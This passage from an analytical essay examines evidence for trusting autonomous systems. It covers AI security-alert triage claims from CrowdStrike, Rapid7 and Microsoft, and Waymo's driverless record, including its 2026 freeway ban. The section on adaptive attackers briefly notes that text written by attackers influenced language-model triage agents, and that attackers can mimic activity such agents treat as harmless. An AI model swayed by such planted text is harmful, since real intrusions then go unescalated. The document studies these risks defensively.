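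The improvement is impressive, but the test is narrow. Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated those two types and closed everything else would have missed only five attack alerts (2.2%). But those five probably include both alerts about an attacker gaining administrator rights, which matter much more than another sign of someone probing a website.

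In a smaller test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 of 100 alerts correctly. It caught all 50 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts. But if only 10 of 1,000 alerts were attacks, a model with the same error rates would escalate about 79 harmless alerts along with those 10.

### CrowdStrike's 98% agreement

The security company CrowdStrike reports that its triage system, Charlotte AI, agreed with expert analysts on Falcon Complete, the company's team that monitors customers' systems, on more than 98% of decisions. CrowdStrike trained the system on that team's past triage decisions. In Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), a CrowdStrike executive describes the training data as millions of detections that the team reviewed and labelled by hand.

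The 98% therefore measures how well the system reproduces one team's judgement, including any mistakes the team makes consistently. A CrowdStrike data sheet makes the stronger claim of "+98% accuracy". Supporting that claim would require correct answers from a source other than the team that taught the system.

A single percentage also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it can be high even for a system that misses every attack. A customer would need to know the number of alerts, the results for each alert type and the share of real attacks that the system closed. These figures matter more because the system can also trigger responses such as isolating a computer.

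Rapid7 (2025), another security company, advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate". If this is the share of harmless alerts that its system closes, a system that closed every alert would score 100%.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft has published much better evidence about its phishing agent, which closes reported emails it classifies as harmless and sends the rest to analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) first tested the agent on 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts found that 11 were malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly.

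Eleven malicious emails without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 24%. Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples suggest that the agent does miss about 20%, and that about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. For every 1,000 reports, with 11.9% malicious, this works out as follows:

| Agent's decision | Malicious emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Send to an analyst | 95 | 24 |
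| Close | 24 | 857 |

The agent would be right about 95% of the emails while closing a fifth of the malicious ones.

Analysts working alone weren't clearly better. Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 analysts to work with or without the agent's help, and planted some wrong verdicts to test their reactions. The group without help caught 79% of malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. When the agent had 80% precision and recall, the agent and analysts together caught 70%, partly because analysts rejected some of its correct warnings. After adjusting for experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference in the share caught, but the agent's help could still have lowered it.

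Bono argues that analysts needn't review the emails the agent closes, because they tend to accept its verdicts anyway. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly called harmless, while analysts working without help missed 17%. This automation bias makes review less useful, but not worthless. At these rates, analysts who saw the verdicts would find about 13 of the 24 malicious emails in the "Close" row, and analysts who didn't would find about 20. Reviewing all 881 closed emails at two minutes each would take 29 hours, so having analysts review a random sample without seeing the verdicts is more practical.

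Microsoft advertises that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". In the trial, analysts identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, mostly because the agent had removed harmless ones from the queue. Even with an agent that made no mistakes, the share of malicious emails the analysts caught rose only from 79% to 88%.

### Disagreement and fatigue among analysts

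All these figures depend on the people who supply the correct answers. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts half an hour to judge six real alarms from their own security centre. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 cases (83%), with three unanswered cases counted as wrong. All 12 recognised a routine scan by the organisation's own equipment, but three dismissed an alarm about a computer trying to contact an attacker's server. The security software had blocked the connection, but the infection still needed attention.

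In the individual answers, two analysts who judged the same alarm disagreed about 23% of the time. A system that made no mistakes would have agreed with these analysts on only 87% of their decisions, well below CrowdStrike's 98%. A very high agreement rate may therefore reflect easy cases or shared habits as well as accuracy. CrowdStrike's figure could still be right, because Moosmann and colleagues deliberately included difficult alarms.

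Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. Some analysts had simply recognised that the activity looked normal. An agent that learns from such decisions may dismiss whatever looks familiar.

Chen and colleagues treat differences between analysts' labels as differences in standards rather than errors. This is reasonable when two analysts disagree about whether a minor risk deserves a colleague's time. But if they disagree about whether a computer is infected, one of them must be wrong.

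Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, probably makes the labels worse. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes detection systems in which more than 95% of alarms are false and cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare. It also notes that few experiments have measured this effect among security analysts.

In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 people who work in security centres said their concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance on language models.

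### Attackers who adapt

The statistical limits on an agent's error rate assume that future cases will resemble past ones. An attacker can make that assumption false because, unlike a customer with a broken mug, an attacker has a reason to study how the agent makes decisions and can repeat whatever it mistakes for harmless activity.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 alerts of one type a month, including ten from real attacks, and catches nine of the ten. If attackers then change their behaviour so that the agent misses all ten, the overall agreement rate falls by only 0.09 percentage points. A random audit of 300 closed alerts would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten attacks.

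Turcotte and colleagues consider this risk low for the Sophos system. They argue that an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough to mislead the analysts the system learns from, and would more likely try to avoid setting off an alert. This argument is weaker for language-model agents, which may have to read text that the attacker wrote. In Barnes's simulation, such text sometimes influenced all four models. Chen and colleagues left deliberate manipulation out of their tests, so their results don't show how well the agent would resist it.

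The right decision can also change after defenders act. Once a firewall blocks a known malicious address, an alert about that address may no longer need escalation. Chen and colleagues therefore propose rebuilding the agent's instructions from recent cases when a check of closed alerts finds a missed threat or when accuracy drops significantly. If no new version catches every threat in those recent cases, people take over triage.

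A security centre can also use seeded checks based on new kinds of attack, which would reveal a weakness before an audit contains enough real attacks to show it. Humans should still review a random sample of every alert type, so that attackers can't rely on any type going unwatched.

Other organisations need similar precautions wherever someone can profit from fooling the agent. Refunds and address changes attract fraudsters, so a good record last spring is weaker evidence for those tasks than for order queries. The distinction between closing an alert and isolating a machine also applies to customer service. If the customer-service company let its agent dismiss fraud warnings, it should still require separate evidence before letting the agent freeze a customer's account.

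Sophos also doesn't train later versions of its system on alerts that the system closed. The customer-service company should likewise exclude refunds that nobody reviewed from its training data. Otherwise, it would train a new version of the agent on the old version's mistakes as if they were employees' decisions.

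## Evidence from autonomous driving

Companies that run self-driving cars let them drive alone only in some conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, covering types of road, places, speeds, weather and times of day. A company might allow its cars on San Francisco's streets in light rain but not on freeways or in snow. These domains are the field's task categories, because a company or a regulator can add or remove one without changing the others.

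Driving conditions are harder to sort than customer requests because a single trip can pass from a city street to a freeway and into fog, and a lane open in the afternoon may be closed at night. The car therefore has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. When Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its cars over flooded roads in 2026, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps as an interim remedy, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

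### How Waymo gained its domains

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In October 2018, Waymo became the first company to reach the second stage. Waymo limited its driverless test cars to Mountain View and four neighbouring communities, an area it said it knew well (Hawkins, 2018). It opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and began charging for them throughout San Francisco in 2023.

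Until November 2025, Waymo's California DMV permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the Los Angeles area, mainly the city itself, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then added much larger areas, including San Diego and Sacramento. The California Public Utilities Commission, which separately oversees paid rides, approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for the larger area in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

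Waymo introduced freeway rides as a separate step, starting with a select group of riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix (ABC7 Bay Area, *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area*, 2025). A year later, it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without withdrawing its permit.

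The mileage requirement is only a basic filter, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A system as safe as those drivers would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a system five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance.

### The freeway withdrawal of 2026

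Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction well before November. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six events in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

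In June, the company installed software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the car when it might be in one. The company began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and passengers gradually got freeway rides back from late July, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The recall report describes the changes but gives no test results.

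The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo says that in the closed-lane incidents its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt.

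On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports, noted that the new incidents followed the corrective actions taken after May. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide the same day. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

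This demotion was well targeted but late. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day, but in the autumn it kept offering freeway rides for almost six weeks after the first incident and stopped only when the regulator acted.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo still had no final fix for this problem, and that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

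California will lift its freeway restriction when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A clearer condition would specify how many construction closures the cars must handle correctly, because most freeway miles contain no construction and so don't test this ability. If the cars handled 300 separate closures correctly with a specialist at the wheel, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

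A software update alone is weak evidence that a problem is gone. NHTSA is investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### What the overall crash rate says about freeways

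By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 crashes instead of an expected 1,024.

This figure provides almost no evidence about freeways, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo said in an earlier edition of its data page that it had too few freeway miles for a separate comparison and planned to publish one when it had enough. Even that comparison would miss the closed-lane incidents because none of them caused a crash, although driving at speed past road workers is dangerous even if the car hits nobody.

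The average also hides differences between types of crash on city streets:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these, another driver may have run into the Waymo.

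Waymo's results also vary by city, from 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco to 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86.

### Disengagements as disagreements with a human

Before companies had enough driverless miles to compare crash rates, the best-known measure was how often test cars disengaged. A car disengages when it leaves autonomous mode, either because the safety driver takes over or because the system detects a failure. A takeover is a disagreement between the system and a human, much like a correction in approval mode. California required companies to report disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

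The rankings were misleading, partly because companies counted disengagements differently. Apple's report for 2018 showed one about every 1.1 miles. Partway through the reporting period, Apple began counting only "important" disengagements, and by that definition it had one about every 2,000 miles. Most of that difference came from the new definition rather than from better driving.

Routes differed as well, and a company that tested on wide suburban roads would have fewer takeovers than one that tested in central San Francisco, even with the same software. Companies also told their safety drivers to take over whenever they had doubts. This is sensible during testing, but it makes the software look worse when the driver is cautious and better when the driver is inattentive. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

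Cruise, then owned by General Motors, shows that a good disengagement rate did not guarantee safe driverless operation. For 2022, it reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles of testing with safety drivers, or one every 95,901 miles. Waymo reported one about every 17,000 miles. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly briefing.

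Using the rate as a target would also give companies a reason to discourage takeovers, including necessary ones. California's 2026 rules focus reporting more on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

### Simulating what would have happened

Companies can separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened:

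1. The car records its surroundings and its own planned movements before the takeover.
2. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and remove the driver's intervention.
3. The software continues to drive, while models of the other road users react to it.
4. If the car hits something, the simulator estimates how serious the collision would have been.

Google's first disengagement report to California covered 424,331 miles driven in 2014 and 2015 by the project that became Waymo. It counted 69 takeovers in which safe operation required the driver to act. In simulation, only 13 of these would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. The report excluded thousands of routine takeovers, so the share of all takeovers that prevented a collision was much lower than 13 in 69.

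*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers and 65,000 without, all in the Phoenix area. It reports 18 actual collisions or other contacts and 29 simulated ones that would have happened without a takeover. Counting only actual events would have missed more than half of the total. Five of the eight most serious events were simulated.

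The results depend on how the simulator models other people. If a simulated driver brakes sooner than a real one would, a necessary takeover can look unnecessary. The method also examines only moments when a person intervened, so it would leave out a near miss with a cyclist whom neither the car nor its safety driver noticed.

Waymo has also simulated its software in place of human drivers in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the software avoids common human mistakes, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

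### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla can collect human decisions on a much larger scale because its customers drive its cars every day. It can run software in shadow mode and compare the software's predictions or plans with what happened. Elon Musk described shadow mode in 2016 as a way to show that the system would have prevented accidents.

The best-documented use of running driving software without letting it control the car is finding training examples. At a Tesla event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then head of its AI team, explained how the company developed software to predict when another car would cut in. Tesla ran the predictor in customers' cars without letting it affect their driving, collected cases it got wrong and used them for further training. In a 2021 talk, Karpathy described seven rounds of this process for a vision system, with 221 triggers that made cars record particular situations.

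Tesla hasn't published an agreement rate from shadow mode, a threshold for releasing a feature, or separate results for different roads. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much agreement with drivers has influenced its decisions to give the software control.

Even a high rate of agreement with human drivers would be weak evidence of safety, because ordinary drivers break rules. Many roll slowly through stop signs, and Tesla once let its driver-assistance software do the same at some intersections. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in 2022 to remove the feature after NHTSA objected. Software that stopped completely at those intersections would have been correct to disagree with many drivers.

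Crashes are also too rare for an agreement rate to capture. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles, human drivers are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or 38 million seconds of driving at 25 miles an hour. Software that differed from the driver in one second out of 100,000 would differ for about 380 seconds between crashes. Most of those differences might be harmless choices of lane or speed, but a single failure to detect a pedestrian would matter more than all of them.

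### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

If agreement can't establish safety, a company can count crashes instead, but fatal crashes are extremely rare. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that, by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

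The table compares the example of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, with Waymo's pace between April and June 2026, when it added about 51 million driverless miles.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | 100 cars in the 2016 example | Waymo's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
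| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years | 54 years |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before companies put the cars into service. That is still true for deaths, but cars in service have since driven far more miles than testing could have covered. Waymo's driverless total was one million miles in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023) and over 22 million by June 2024 (Waymo, 2024). Judging by its recent pace, the total passed 275 million in July 2026.

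The calculation assumes no deaths, so passing that number doesn't settle the question. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one would count. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo said its data up to March 2026 still covered too few miles for a reliable result on deaths alone.

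For less extreme outcomes, self-driving cars have now driven enough miles to largely resolve Kalra and Paddock's concern. Waymo's cars have been in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current system, Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua. Waymo combines versions because smaller groups of miles give less precise results, but it now drives enough to look at shorter periods. Subtracting its March totals from its June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in three months, if it didn't revise the earlier count. That is 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March. The improvement could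 be chance, but at the human rate there would have been about 190 injury crashes over the same miles. Three months of driving is therefore enough to detect a large change on city streets, but not yet in a small domain such as freeway construction zones.

### Crash rates and safety cases

Crash rates have replaced disengagements as the main public evidence because they measure harm directly and don't depend on a safety driver's caution. Choosing a fair human crash rate for comparison is the difficult part. Waymo calculates one from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most because crash rates vary within a city.

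Waymo also adjusts the human rate for crashes that people don't report. According to NHTSA, 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deploys provide a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for them. They also show an 82% reduction.

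The result has been fairly stable. Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues at Waymo found 85% fewer injury crashes after 7.14 million miles, although the cities and some of the methods have changed since. An analysis by an independent team would be more reassuring, but Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat its calculations.

The average driver may be too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, based on more than 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and still had 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. However, claims and crash rates don't capture every kind of harm. For example, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, but crash rates don't include this because there was no crash.

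Crash rates are also available only after the cars are on the road, so a company needs other evidence before it deploys cars in a new domain. A safety case is meant to provide that evidence. The company breaks the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk into smaller claims, sets acceptance criteria for each, and supports them with simulations, track tests, supervised driving and operating procedures. The company can later use crash rates to check whether the argument was sound. The safety case can still include a disengagement rate, but as one piece of evidence rather than a measure of overall safety.

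A good safety case makes claims that cover the situations that matter. Waymo says it assesses every new combination of software and hardware against set criteria before release, yet its cars entered closed lanes again after the June update. A convincing case for returning them to freeways would need a specific claim that they recognise closures and stay out of them. The evidence would have to come from many different closures, because millions of safe miles on city streets can't support that claim.
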